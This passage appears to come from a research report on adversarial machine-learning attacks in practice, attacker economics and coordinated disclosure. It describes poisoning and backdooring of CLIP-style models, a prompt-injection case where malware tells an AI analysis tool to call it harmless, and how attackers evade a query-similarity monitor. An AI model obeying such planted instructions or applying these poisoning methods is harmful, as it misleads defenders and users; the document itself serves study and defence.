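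**Human review.** A change to a picture that misleads an encoder may not mislead a person looking at it. The work of Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, shows that human review is useful but slow. From February 2026 it asked Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about claims that its staff were checking. In five months it found 39 major errors, with no sign that anyone had attacked the models. Several models sometimes made the same error, such as saying that an AI-generated picture of Earth from the Artemis II mission was real. Some models gave the right answer days after Full Fact published an article, often citing it, while others kept repeating the error.

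Staff can't review every reply at that pace. A provider could have them review only replies that are spreading quickly or that concern medicine, food or accusations of crime. Zhang and colleagues also propose that platforms build a way to spread retractions once someone finds a false answer.

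## Whether real attackers use published attacks

Researchers built the attacks in all six cases above. A researcher can spend months on an elegant method because the method is the result, but a criminal wants the easiest one that works. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that criminals mostly get past machine learning systems with simple tricks, and that the gradient attacks in research papers would rarely be worth the effort. The team, which includes people from Meta and the Norton Research Group, doesn't dispute that gradient attacks work.

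### Three cases from industry

Spam on Facebook has to get past four layers of checks. One looks for automation, another for fake or stolen accounts, and a third for unusual behaviour, such as acting much faster than a normal user. Only the last examines the content of a post, using the kind of neural network that researchers usually attack. A spammer typically can't tell which layer blocked a post, and the same post may get different responses at different times. This makes it hard to learn from repeated queries, which the automation checks would tend to stop anyway.

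The second case concerns phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. Apruzzese and colleagues studied the records of a commercial detector that classifies such pages from screenshots. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and referred 9,174 to human analysts because its classifications were uncertain. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they found 100 that might be adversarial examples.

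The changes on those 100 pages were crude. Phishers altered the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped the logo or other content on 20, and left out the company's name on 16. Some wrote "Passwrd" so that software looking for login words would miss it. Phishers have used similar tricks against text-reading software for decades.

This is good evidence that simple tricks are common, but weaker evidence that gradient attacks are rare. The sample contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. A fully successful attack would make the detector classify a page as harmless with high confidence, so no analyst would have seen it. The researchers admit that they can't prove how anyone made a given page without asking the attacker, and they end their paper by allowing that real attackers may compute gradients.

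Public records have similar gaps. In August 2022 the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, held over 1,600 reports. Searches found two for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". But the database can include only attacks that somebody noticed, recognised and reported.

The third case is a 2021 competition in which contestants had 42 days to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but scored below 0.1 on seven detectors. Four teams succeeded with every page on every detector. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, used 320 queries but made their last submission on day 42. Someone working alone used 608 queries and finished on day 12. The fourth-placed team used 9,982 queries, probably because it had automated most of the work.

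Query counts are therefore a poor measure of how much work an attack takes. Debenedetti and colleagues' formula, which gives extra weight to flagged queries, has the same limitation because it has no term for labour. The number of days isn't a reliable measure either, since the winners waited to see how others were doing. They had planned to copy the detectors, which takes many queries, but changed their minds when they saw that the leader had used only a few hundred. A criminal with less need to limit queries might have kept to the original plan.

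### What an attacker pays and earns

Apruzzese and colleagues want defenders to start with what an attack costs the attacker and what it earns, because its likelihood depends on both. The defender combines that likelihood with the damage the attack would do to estimate the risk, and then decides whether a countermeasure is worth its cost.

A phisher's choice can illustrate this. Suppose the phisher sends out N pages, of which a share s get past the detector. Each of those earns v on average, each page costs m to make, and the method has a fixed cost F. Then

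profit = N · (s · v − m) − F

The table uses invented figures for 500 pages, with v at $50.

| | Blurred logo | Gradient attack | Gradient attack with a cheaper tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | $200 | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| Cost per page | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| Pages that get past the detector | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| Profit | $6,800 | −$5,500 | $12,500 |

The gradient attack gets twice as many pages through but loses money. It would beat the blurred logo only if the phisher could send more than 1,320 pages before the defender repaired the detector. If other layers of defence stop four out of five pages that fool the detector, v falls to $10 and the phisher needs more than 6,600 pages. If v is $50 and the phisher uses the cheaper tool, 120 pages are enough.

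Research papers contain few real figures for such a calculation. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 27% did not mention cost, and those that measured it often left out human time and expertise. Most (63%) used images, only 5% considered malware, phishing or network intrusion, and one in five tested a real system.

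Some of the papers did examine more than the model. In one, researchers made real cars stop by showing them a flat "phantom" figure of a person. The car's model correctly detected a human shape, and the car stopped because its designers had given such shapes priority. An attacker who can do this doesn't need to make the model misclassify anything.

### Attacks on network monitors

Gradient attacks are hard to use against network intrusion detection systems, which monitor traffic for signs of a break-in and alert the network's managers. The intruder usually can't see the alerts, so they can't query the model, and they don't have its parameters either.

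elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, a study first posted in 2023 and since revised, break an attack into the steps an intruder would have to complete and identify those of doubtful feasibility. One difficulty is that many published attacks directly change the numbers the model receives, while a real intruder can change only the traffic. For example, suppose a connection has three packets of 100, 200 and 300 bytes, and the gradient favours a larger maximum packet size with the same average. Padding the largest packet to 400 bytes also raises the average from 200 to 233. The intruder could bring it back down with extra small packets, but that would change the packet count. The traffic must also still do what the intruder wants.

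The study's experiments suggest that regular retraining makes these attacks less effective, even without adversarial examples in the training data. In the phisher's calculation, retraining reduces N, the number of attempts over which an attacker can recover the fixed cost.

The same researchers tested about 2,200 network configurations in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026). A small network with one hidden layer and about 30 input features resisted gradient attacks better than deeper, adversarially trained networks. With the largest perturbation budget, attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time on the small network and more than half the time on the deeper ones. The small network also detected ordinary intrusions almost perfectly.

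That result may overstate the small network's robustness. elShehaby and Matrawy attribute part of it to ReLU, a function in the network that turns negative numbers into zero. Where the output is zero, the gradient is also zero, so the attack has less information to use. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* describes earlier work showing that attackers can often get around defences that only hide useful gradients. elShehaby and Matrawy used only three standard gradient attacks, so an adaptive attack might do much better.

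The researchers consider gradient attacks impractical in this field and think random changes to traffic are more realistic. Random changes can be made without knowledge of the model, but their results are inconsistent. A small network is still attractive because it takes less compute to train, whether or not anyone attacks it.

### Whether a defender would notice the preparation

A realistic attack must also include the work that comes before the adversarial example. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* criticises conferences for demanding near-perfect defences while accepting attacks that skip this work. In 2023, two leading security conferences accepted 21 papers on evasion attacks and only four on defences.

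One of the attacks lets a doctor or nurse look at a patient's record without authorisation by hiding the access among other requests, so that the hospital's detector doesn't flag it. Even in the more limited version, the attacker has the detector's parameters and knows 30% of a week's access requests, or nearly 25,000. The critique estimates that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe only 140 requests in a week. This is probably too low, since several people may open one patient's record, but the true figure seems unlikely to approach 25,000. Someone in the IT department might know enough, but could probably bypass the detector altogether.

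The critique also tests whether a defender would notice an attacker's queries. Attackers usually send many slightly different versions of the same input. Against an adversarially trained image classifier, a standard black-box attack succeeded on all 100 test images, after about 72 queries on average. The researchers then added a monitor that compared each query with the previous 50 and raised an alarm if it was very similar to any of them. With the monitor in place, the attack succeeded on only 13 images before the alarm went off.

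Attackers can avoid the alarm by sending enough unrelated pictures between their own queries. This takes time and perhaps money, and they have to guess how far back the monitor's memory goes. The monitor raised no false alarms on more than 130,000 ordinary images and voice recordings from research collections. On a social network, however, thousands of people may upload the same picture, which could trigger false alarms.

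Monitoring doesn't help when the attacker has a copy of the model, as with Magika, Cylance and the ad blockers. The critique's argument is much stronger for services that run only on the defender's computers, but even then an attacker may be able to train a substitute model from ordinary-looking queries.

### Which reported cases involved a criminal

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (first posted in 2023, published in 2025), Raff, Benaroch and Farris examined eight cases that others had presented as practical or real-world attacks. For each, they asked whether anyone would have a reason to carry out the attack, whether an easier route existed, and whether ordinary security measures could stop it.

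| Case | Motive and feasibility | Suggested control |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance bypass | Clear motive, but no confirmed criminal use | A robust model, as one of the few options |
| Proofpoint spam filter, copied using scores left in email headers | Other parts of the filter still worked | None needed |
| Face recognition firm's leaked code and data | Possible white-box attack after an ordinary security failure | Offline storage and limited query answers, plus a robust model |
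| Printed patch on a hat to defeat face recognition | Academic test; the patch attracts attention | Cropping the image or human review |
| Sound that defeats voice verification | Academic test in a room of known size | Accepting only registered devices |
| Copying a translation service | Little easier than building one | None needed |
| Bing's alleged copying of Google's results | A real dispute; Microsoft denied it | None needed |
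| Chinese tax-invoice fraud | Criminals carried it out | In-person registration and a cryptographic key |

Only the tax fraud is a clear case of criminals deceiving a model. According to *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, two fraudsters, starting in 2018, used a deepfake app to turn high-definition photographs of other people into lifelike images. They used a modified phone to feed these images to the face recognition system in place of the camera's picture. With the false identities, they ran a shell company that issued fake tax invoices. Raff and colleagues, citing a 2021 *Wall Street Journal* report, put the proceeds at $77 million.

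The fraudsters apparently did not need gradients. They could try as often as they liked without penalty, and because they replaced the camera's input, they avoided the lighting and angle problems that complicate attacks on road signs. The case fits Apruzzese and colleagues' view well, but it also shows that a simple attack on a model can be very profitable.

One case in eight isn't a reliable rate, because most of the cases come from MITRE ATLAS, which includes many research exercises. Raff and colleagues also excluded some of the simplest attacks by leaving out those that relied only on human effort, such as the one in which Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to write racist messages. This report described other criminal cases earlier, including the malware that carried news text and the files valid in two formats at once. Researchers identified both by inspecting files from real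 attacks.

Such files don't show whether the criminals learned the trick from a published paper. Raff and colleagues call even the Cylance bypass a rediscovery of the "good word" attack, which researchers had described in 2005 as a way to get spam past filters.

### When a robust model is worth its cost

Raff and colleagues also estimate when a company should accept the lower accuracy that usually comes with a robust model. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs c_n and a successful attack costs c_a. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model gets attacks wrong only as often as it gets other inputs wrong. Before training costs, the robust model is the better choice if

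z < (c_a · p · A) / (c_n · (1 − p) + c_a · p)

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, this simplifies to z < A · p. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate (A) and attacks make up 1% of inputs (p), the accuracy lost to robust training (z) must be less than 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model must be more than 94.05% accurate. Robust training can also take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation. On these figures, most companies should keep the ordinary model.

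The acceptable loss rises quickly with the cost of a successful attack, reaching about 8.7 points when an attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs may differ by orders of magnitude, for example when a fraudster moves a loan beyond the lender's reach.

The formula may overstate the value of real robust models, because adversarial training at Gmail gave almost no protection against changes larger than those used in training. It also assumes that the attack rate p is fixed, but criminals who learn that a model is easy to fool will probably attack it more often, so a company that has seen few attacks can't assume that the rate will stay low.

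Controls outside the model are often cheaper. A company can require a credit card or security key to use the model, add rules that are hard to evade, or retrain often enough that an attack soon stops working. Raff and colleagues also recommend having people carefully check a random sample of decisions to estimate an upper limit on how common successful attacks are. If the checkers can recognize successful attacks and find none in 300 decisions, the rate is probably below 1%, because a 1% rate would produce that result only about 5% of the time.

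According to the paper, governments, banks and companies whose models go into other companies' products need robust models anyway. So do organisations whose models criminals have stolen or can extract from a product, as with Cylance. Hospitals face less immediate risk because criminals can earn more from ransomware with less effort, and someone who wanted to falsify a diagnosis would find it easier to edit the medical record than to alter the scan.

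### When the gradient attack becomes the cheaper one

A simple trick isn't always easier for an attacker than a gradient attack. In Gmail, the gradient attack was easier because the router's model was public and the alternative was to get malware past a strong scanner. But attacking such a model doesn't always require a gradient, since Lagadec fooled the public version of Magika without one.

Raff and colleagues expect more cases like Gmail's. They write that if companies improve their ordinary security but neglect robustness, adversarial attacks will eventually become the easiest option for attackers.

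Published tools reduce the effort further. About half of the 88 papers in Apruzzese and colleagues' review came with source code, and IBM's free Adversarial Robustness Toolbox includes ready-made versions of standard attacks. But these tools may save attackers less effort than they seem to. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in 2022 that optimising an adversarial example "is not the expensive part". In his view, it is more expensive to build a tool that can produce many different attacks without leaving an obvious mark on them.

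AI systems that write software could reduce this larger expense. In 2023 Carlini used a language model to help him break AI-Guardian, a defence published at a leading security conference, according to a paper cited in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*. His success suggests that an expert can hand over some of the programming, but it doesn't show that a novice could have done the same, because Carlini had been breaking such defences for years. A better test of the danger would measure how many hours people of different skill levels need to produce a working attack, with and without an AI agent.

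Language models have also made new, simple tricks possible. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions to a model in material that it will process. Malware authors who expect an AI tool to analyse their program can add a sentence telling the tool to report the program as harmless. This takes almost no effort, so criminals have good reason to try it before gradient-based attacks.

Cheaper programming would save attackers little on simple tricks, because those already take little work. In the phisher's example, a tenfold cut in cost saves $180 on the blurred logo and $18,000 on the gradient attack. If AI agents make labour cheap, costs will fall the most for attacks that now look too laborious for criminals.

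## Notifying those affected before publication

If AI agents make it easier to turn a paper into a working attack, defenders will have less time to react once the paper is out. Coordinated disclosure gives them time beforehand. The researcher finds someone who can act, reports the flaw, helps them reproduce it and agrees on a publication date. The defender repairs the system, someone tests the repair, and the researcher publishes. Security researchers developed this process for ordinary software, where a flaw usually sits in particular lines of code. Nearly every step is different for a learned model, because it has no faulty line to correct.

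Suppose an online marketplace uses an image filter to block adverts for guns, and a researcher finds that the filter passes many photographs of guns if they have a certain patterned border.

### Finding someone who can act

The obvious people to notify are the marketplace's engineers, who could crop the edges of every picture. But they may have built the filter on another company's image encoder, which only that company can retrain. Other websites that use the encoder may have the same weakness, and the researcher has no list of them.

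Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, recommend that a company in the marketplace's position either forward such reports to the maker of the underlying model or state publicly which models it uses. To measure how easy it is to report a flaw, they also searched for the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies, taken from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm.

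Of these companies, 40% ran a bug bounty, which pays for valid reports, 16% had a policy for accepting reports without payment, and 8% offered only a contact address or similar channel. The remaining 36% had no public channel. Makers of general-purpose models were the least likely to lack one, at 8%, compared with 68% of companies that sell platforms for data science and machine learning.

A company that accepts reports about its software may not accept reports about its models. Only 18% of the 264 companies mentioned AI flaws or products in their policies. The table shows how often policies that named a type of flaw accepted or excluded reports of it.

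| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Jailbreaking (making a model ignore its safety rules) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements that a model makes up) | 1 | 6 |

The acceptance rate for reports of adversarial examples is 80%, but it is based on only five mentions in company policies. At least 259 of the 264 companies did not state publicly whether they accept such reports. Some might still accept one, since Cursor, which makes a programming tool, fixed a prompt injection flaw although its policy did not mention AI.

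How a researcher describes the flaw may also matter. When policies defined an AI flaw by the security goal it violates, such as keeping data private, they accepted it in 29 of 32 mentions. The marketplace's engineers may therefore respond better to "a banned seller can advertise guns" than to a report about perturbation norms. This is only an inference, because Piao and colleagues studied the policies, not how companies handled actual reports.

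The policies are also changing quickly. At least 20 companies made AI-related updates in 2024, and more than 15 did so in 2025 by August. But companies can take years to respond to research. Google and Microsoft became the first to accept reports of model extraction in 2023, seven years after the first such academic attack.

### Reporting and reproducing the flaw

An engineer can often reproduce an ordinary software bug from a version number and a list of steps, but a model's output can depend on much more. The researcher should send the exact image file, because resizing or compressing it may remove the change that fools the model. The report should also give the date of the test, since a provider can update a model without changing its name. If the model answers questions, the report should include the exact question asked.

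Some models give different answers to the same input, so a single failure proves little. Piao and colleagues found that five companies exclude AI flaws that are hard to reproduce. Meta, for example, rejected those that "cannot consistently be reproduced". A success rate with a comparison is more persuasive than a single failure. If the filter passes 60 of 100 gun photographs with the border and two of the same 100 without it, the engineers can see that the border causes the failure. The Gmail test used a single message and had no such comparison.

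Even a good report may get no useful answer. Piao and colleagues describe how Boucher and others told several companies that an invisible change to a text's encoding could mislead their language models. The researchers received little response, and most of the companies did not fix the problem at the time.

When a company doesn't answer, or a flaw affects too many companies for one researcher to contact, a coordinating organisation can help. The 2026 ethics guidelines of USENIX, the association behind a leading security conference, suggest bodies such as CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Coordination seems well suited to transfer attacks, which may affect many models at once. But companies often don't reveal which encoder they use, so the coordinator has the same difficulty as the researcher in identifying which companies are affected.

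Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, point to another problem of scale. Reviewers encourage researchers to test an attack on as many models as possible. Researchers can automate those tests, but notifying the companies requires a personal exchange with each one, so adding 30 models to an experiment may add 30 exchanges.

For models that anyone can download, Lent and colleagues recommend making a reasonable effort to reach the provider. They suggest emailing the people who wrote the accompanying paper, or opening an issue on GitHub or Hugging Face, where developers share most such models. Anyone can read an ordinary issue on a public project, so posting the details there would publish the flaw. The researcher could instead use the issue to ask for a private contact.

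### Agreeing on a publication date

Lent and colleagues recommend contacting the relevant parties 60 to 90 days before publication. This range is a practical compromise, and they do not base it on measurements of how long it takes to repair models. Zhang and colleagues offered xAI two months, which is at the lower end of the range.

A fixed period suits some models better than others. BlackBerry Cylance corrected the scoring on its servers within three days, and Magika took less than a week to train on one graphics card. Retraining a large general-purpose model can cost too much for a single flaw, so its maker may prefer to wait for the next planned version. A researcher who agreed to wait for a complete repair might never get to publish. It makes more sense to set a date and add whatever protection is possible before then. The marketplace could crop borders in the first week and replace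 the encoder months later.

Somebody else may find the flaw while researchers wait to report it, so USENIX argues that they should notify the responsible party as soon as they discover it. The 60 to 90 days is the time between that notice and publication, so it isn't a reason to delay telling the company.

Publishing too soon is also risky. Lent and colleagues cite a 2022 report by the security company Rapid7, which found that attackers had used more than half of widely exploited flaws within a day of disclosure. That figure excludes flaws that attackers did not exploit widely, and it mostly reflects ordinary software. Criminals seem less interested in gradient attacks, so the average adversarial example is probably less dangerous. But a simple trick like the game text used against Cylance could spread just as fast.

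Academic publishing is often slow enough to cover the notice period. The first deadline for papers at the 2026 USENIX Security Symposium was 26 August 2025, and no papers could appear in the proceedings until after 15 January 2026, at least 142 days later. Researchers who needed longer could request an embargo until the conference opened on 12 August 2026. But USENIX allowed them to post their papers online during the review, and doing so would remove the delay.

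Giving notice before submission also spares reviewers a difficult choice. Lent and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a reviewer reads an anonymous paper about a severe flaw in software that the reviewer's employer supports. Warning the employer would protect users but break the confidentiality of the review. If the researchers have already told the company, the reviewer has no need to break confidentiality.

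### Repairing the model and testing the repair

Retraining a model changes many parameters at once, so it may remove one error and introduce others, as adversarial training did with Magika. Lent and colleagues note that a simple patch can't entirely fix a flaw in a model, so users also need advice on reducing the risk or deciding whether to accept it.

Some companies cite this difficulty as a reason not to pay for reports. According to Piao and colleagues, OpenAI excluded flaws in its models from its bug bounty because they were not separate problems that it could "fix directly", although it accepted reports of them through another channel. Google argued that the risk of abuse is often inherent in a product's features, and created a separate bounty programme for such reports.

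Handling these reports separately is reasonable because the people who train a model may not be the ones who fix its software. But the lack of a complete fix is a poor reason to ignore a report. Even if the model never improves, the marketplace could help by having human reviewers check adverts with patterned borders, or by limiting how quickly new sellers can post.

A repair may also work only against the reported example. Suppose the marketplace adds pictures with the border to its training data, and the border's success rate falls from 60% to 3%. If the researcher then designs a new border for the repaired filter that succeeds 55% of the time, the model has learned to recognise one pattern, but the general weakness remains.

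The retest therefore has to be an adaptive attack, designed for the repaired system. Such attacks are hard to turn into a standard test. Tramèr and colleagues found that designers often tested their defence with an attack that had beaten an earlier one, without adapting the attack to the new defence. The researchers broke thirteen defences, and no single strategy would have defeated all of them. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

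They also found that in several of the designers' tests, a higher loss did not reliably mean that the attack was closer to success. Because an attack searches for an input with a high loss, even a perfect search could end with an input that the model classified correctly. A tester who relies on such an attack might call a repair robust when the attack failed only because it was maximizing the wrong quantity.

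The researcher who found the flaw is often a good person to run the retest, since they already know one way to attack the model. The company would have to give them access to the repaired model early enough to revise the repair before publication if it fails. An independent laboratory can run the retest instead, as SE Labs did for Cylance.

A successful repair still doesn't reach every copy. Anyone who downloaded the encoder can keep using the old version, and its maker may not know who they are. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* gives a similar example involving training data. Researchers found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a huge collection of images and captions from the web. Its creators took it offline, but that didn't change the models already trained on it. Each provider had to choose between retraining its model and accepting the risk that it would produce illegal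 material.

The paper should help people who still use an old copy of the system. It should say which versions the researcher tested, how well the attack works before and after the repair, and what people can do if they can't update. It should also record whom the researcher told and how they responded, as the USENIX guidelines request. The researcher can decide separately whether to include the attack code.

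### How many papers report giving notice

Lent and colleagues looked for evidence of coordinated disclosure in 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language models, published between 2019 and 2024. They checked the sections where researchers usually mention disclosure and searched the rest of each paper for words such as "disclose" and "contact". None of the papers reported notifying anyone, and 41 did not discuss ethics at all.

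Many of these papers describe attacks on models that the researchers had trained themselves, or on older public models such as BERT and RoBERTa, so giving notice may have seemed pointless. Lent and colleagues disagree about the older models, because many people still use them and Google and Meta still offer official versions. Some papers also describe attacks on newer commercial models without mentioning whether the researchers had told the company. Researchers may have given notice without writing about it, so the result is better evidence that papers don't report notice than that researchers don't give it.

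One good example from outside the sample is from 2024, when Carlini and others found a way to extract part of a commercial language model. They reported it to OpenAI and published only after the company had responded and reduced the risk.

Notifying those affected is more common in computer security as a whole. *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) examined all 1,154 papers from the four leading security conferences of 2024 and found that 257 (22%) mentioned disclosing vulnerabilities.

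Many papers propose a better design or prove a theorem and have no flaw to report, so the other 78% didn't necessarily keep flaws from the people who could fix them. A fairer measure would count only papers that found a weakness in somebody else's system, but the study doesn't give that number. Its count of 839 papers with no discussion of ethics has the same problem, since most of them offered theory, designs or detection methods and did not report specific vulnerabilities.

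The difference between 22% and zero still suggests that researchers in the two fields have different habits. It fits the "zero notification" custom that Spring and colleagues described in machine learning in 2020.

### Conference rules and the law in 2026

Conferences can change these habits because researchers need to publish. According to Sri Ramulu and colleagues, three of the four leading security conferences already set out expectations about disclosure in 2024, while ACM CCS gave only minimal guidance on ethics.

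The rules became stricter for 2026. USENIX required every paper to include an ethics appendix and expected researchers to disclose flaws as soon as they found them. The conference could reject a paper if the researchers had not disclosed the flaws before submitting it and had no convincing argument that waiting was better for the public. The 2026 paper template for ACM CCS refers researchers to the same policy and warns that approval from a university's ethics board isn't always enough. Such boards mainly protect people who take part in experiments, and may offer little guidance on a flaw in a malware detector.

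USENIX's preliminary call for papers for 2027 strongly encourages an ethics appendix but no longer requires one. Reviewers will still assess the ethics of each paper and can reject it on those grounds, and the call refers researchers to the 2026 guidelines for examples and advice. USENIX expects that established kinds of research will need little ethical analysis, which would leave more time for risky cases. The change saves work for researchers with low-risk papers, such as a proof of a theorem about encryption, but it may also make it harder for readers to find out whether researchers gave notice, since fewer papers will have an obvious place for that information.

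Legal reporting duties fall mainly on manufacturers. As adopted in 2024, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to report, from 11 September 2026, any flaw that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A private report of a laboratory attack would not trigger these deadlines, because it isn't evidence that anyone has used the attack against a victim.

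The Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, so an adversarial example against an antivirus product would probably qualify. The Act would not apply to most new cars, which have their own approval rules. From December 2027, it will also require manufacturers to have a policy on coordinated disclosure. This should give researchers a contact at some of the companies that now have none, although the Act does not cover many online services.

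Researchers also face legal risks. Lent and colleagues explain that in the United States, security research is protected by the Justice Department's guidelines for prosecutors, not by a statute. Those guidelines indicate that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith research. A company can also reassure researchers with a safe harbour clause, a promise not to take legal action against those who follow its rules. Piao and colleagues found such clauses in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that didn't.

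### When no deployed system is at risk

Some attacks break a defence that exists only in a paper, so there are no users to protect. Notifying its designers is still useful because the attacker may have made a mistake. When Tramèr and colleagues wrote to the designers of the thirteen defences, they offered code or adversarial examples so the designers could check the results. Twelve of the thirteen groups acknowledged that the attacks worked, and one did not reply.

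Contacting the designers first made the findings more credible than the attackers' word alone. It also gave the designers a chance to object before the paper called their work ineffective, and to warn anyone building on it. This did not require a long delay, since nobody had to repair a product first.

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, went further and argued that the lack of deployment was itself a reason to publish quickly. They studied models such as CLIP, which learn from pictures and captions on the web to give each matching pair similar embeddings. To classify a picture x, the model chooses the label y whose description matches best:

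label(x) = the y with the highest ⟨f(x), g(t_y)⟩

Here f is the image encoder, g is the text encoder, t_y is a description such as "a photo of a basketball", and the brackets measure how similar the two embeddings are.

Their attack is a form of data poisoning, which alters a model's training data and not the input it receives later. The attacker pairs one picture x′ with a set of misleading captions C, and the training set X becomes

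X ∪ {(x′, c) : c in C}

The captions have to vary because, with only one, training could match the pair by changing the caption's embedding, which would not help the attacker. With many different captions, training can match the pairs more easily by changing the embedding of the one picture they share. Adding three such pairs to a collection of three million gave the attacker a 40% chance of making the model assign the picture a wrong label chosen from 1,000 possible labels.

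A related attack plants a backdoor that makes the model give the attacker's label to any picture with a small patch. It succeeded half the time with about 300 poisoned pictures in three million. Anyone who could post images online might attempt these attacks, and Carlini and Terzis wrote that they required little or no technical skill.

They nevertheless considered publishing much safer than staying silent. As far as they knew, nobody yet used these models for anything security-critical. An early warning could stop organisations from assuming that the models were robust and would give researchers as long as possible to develop defences. Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues had similarly presented their attacks on visual ad blockers.

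Later events support the argument about timing. Models of this kind have since spread, and some vision-language models now rely on CLIP's image encoder. If the poisoning attack had become public only in 2026, many more people would have been relying on the affected technology, and its makers would have had to replace encoders that others had already built into their products. Carlini and Terzis used no fundamentally new technique, so staying silent would probably not have kept the attack secret for five years.

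There is less evidence that the warning changed how developers collected data. LAION-5B came out the year after the paper, and the illegal images in it show that nobody had checked everything it contained. The attack relies on that lack of checking, so it matters even if nobody poisoned LAION-5B. Carlini and Terzis acknowledged that reviewing billions of images by hand is impractical and hoped for automatic filters instead.

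Extra time doesn't guarantee a defence. Researchers have had more than a decade to make models resist altered inputs, with only limited success. Early publication gave defenders more time to work on poisoning, a different but related problem, but it could not ensure that they would use that time or that a good solution existed.

The argument for publishing without notice is harder to make today. It depends on knowing that nobody has deployed the technology in a sensitive role, and even in 2021 Carlini and Terzis could say only that they knew of no such use. Companies now build products on public encoders without disclosing which ones. Someone who finds a flaw in a popular encoder should therefore assume that a product already relies on it for security, and should notify the encoder's maker and a coordinator before publishing.

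## Withholding code, prompts and results

Researchers who have notified everyone they can must still decide how much to publish. They can describe an attack only in general terms, or also release the code, the altered inputs that worked and the results for each named product. The Gmail team, for example, published its methods but withheld the attack code.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) set out a framework for judging whether a publication will help attackers or defenders more. They were thinking of AI as a tool for attackers, such as text generators that write fake news, but most of their questions also apply to attacks on classifiers, such as the patterned border that gets 60 of 100 gun photographs past an online marketplace's filter.

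### Who gains from publication

Publication does little harm if attackers would have acquired the knowledge anyway, a factor Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. Gun sellers might discover by trial and error that borders help, and tell each other, but they are much less likely to find the exact pattern if the researcher needed gradients to compute it.

When researchers argue that another group will soon publish the same result, Shevlane and Dafoe would disregard the argument and ask what decision those researchers would want the whole field to make. Otherwise every group could use the same argument to justify publishing.

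Attackers must also be able to use what they read. Few gun sellers could follow a paper on computing borders, but any of them could paste a finished border around a photograph. Publication most helps people who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in that zone depends on what the researcher releases. A new insight helps experts who had nearly reached it themselves, while code helps less skilled people, because experts could rebuild it from the paper. Knowledge meant for defenders can also help attackers. If the marketplace announces that it now crops the edges of pictures, sellers will know to put the pattern somewhere else.

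The same questions apply to defenders. The marketplace's engineers probably know that image filters can be fooled, so a general warning would add little, but they can learn where to look from the border result. Large technology companies may find such flaws themselves. A small website that uses the same image encoder probably won't, so it would gain more from a public warning.

Defenders benefit only if an adequate defence exists and they can deploy it. The marketplace can crop every picture on its own servers, which protects all its users at once. But cropping blocks only one way of exploiting the encoder, and the encoder's maker can't retrain the copies that other companies have downloaded.

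A calculation with invented numbers shows how these factors combine. Let a be the number of sellers who use the border each week and T the number of weeks until the marketplace blocks it. If each seller posts one advert, then

adverts that get through = a · T

If the researcher stays silent, perhaps five sellers a week discover the border and the marketplace takes 40 weeks to notice, so 200 adverts get through. If the researcher publishes everything, 50 sellers a week use the border but the marketplace blocks it in four weeks, so 200 adverts still get through. If the researcher reports it privately and the marketplace blocks it just as quickly, only 20 get through. But on another website that never repairs its filter, publishing the border later would raise the number from five a week to 50 indefinitely. The researcher could reduce that risk by publishing the warning and the cropping advice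 without the image file.

### Why software may be a poor guide

The usual arguments for disclosure come from software security, where Shevlane and Dafoe think those arguments often hold. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers are also fairly likely to find software flaws on their own, so secrecy protects users less.

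Other fields lack these advantages. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how someone with an ordinary key to a building could derive the master key. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in each building. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, although disclosing such a flaw was normal in computer security.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse often exploits social habits, which may be harder to change than locks. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The attack worked because people recognise each other by voice, a useful habit that nobody can patch. Software that detects fake voices might help, but it might require monitoring calls and would sometimes flag real voices. Attackers can also use a detector to train their systems to evade it, which is a reason not to release it freely.

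They tentatively conclude that publication would harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of AI cases. They don't count the other benefits of open research, such as scientific progress, so publication could still be worthwhile overall even in those cases.

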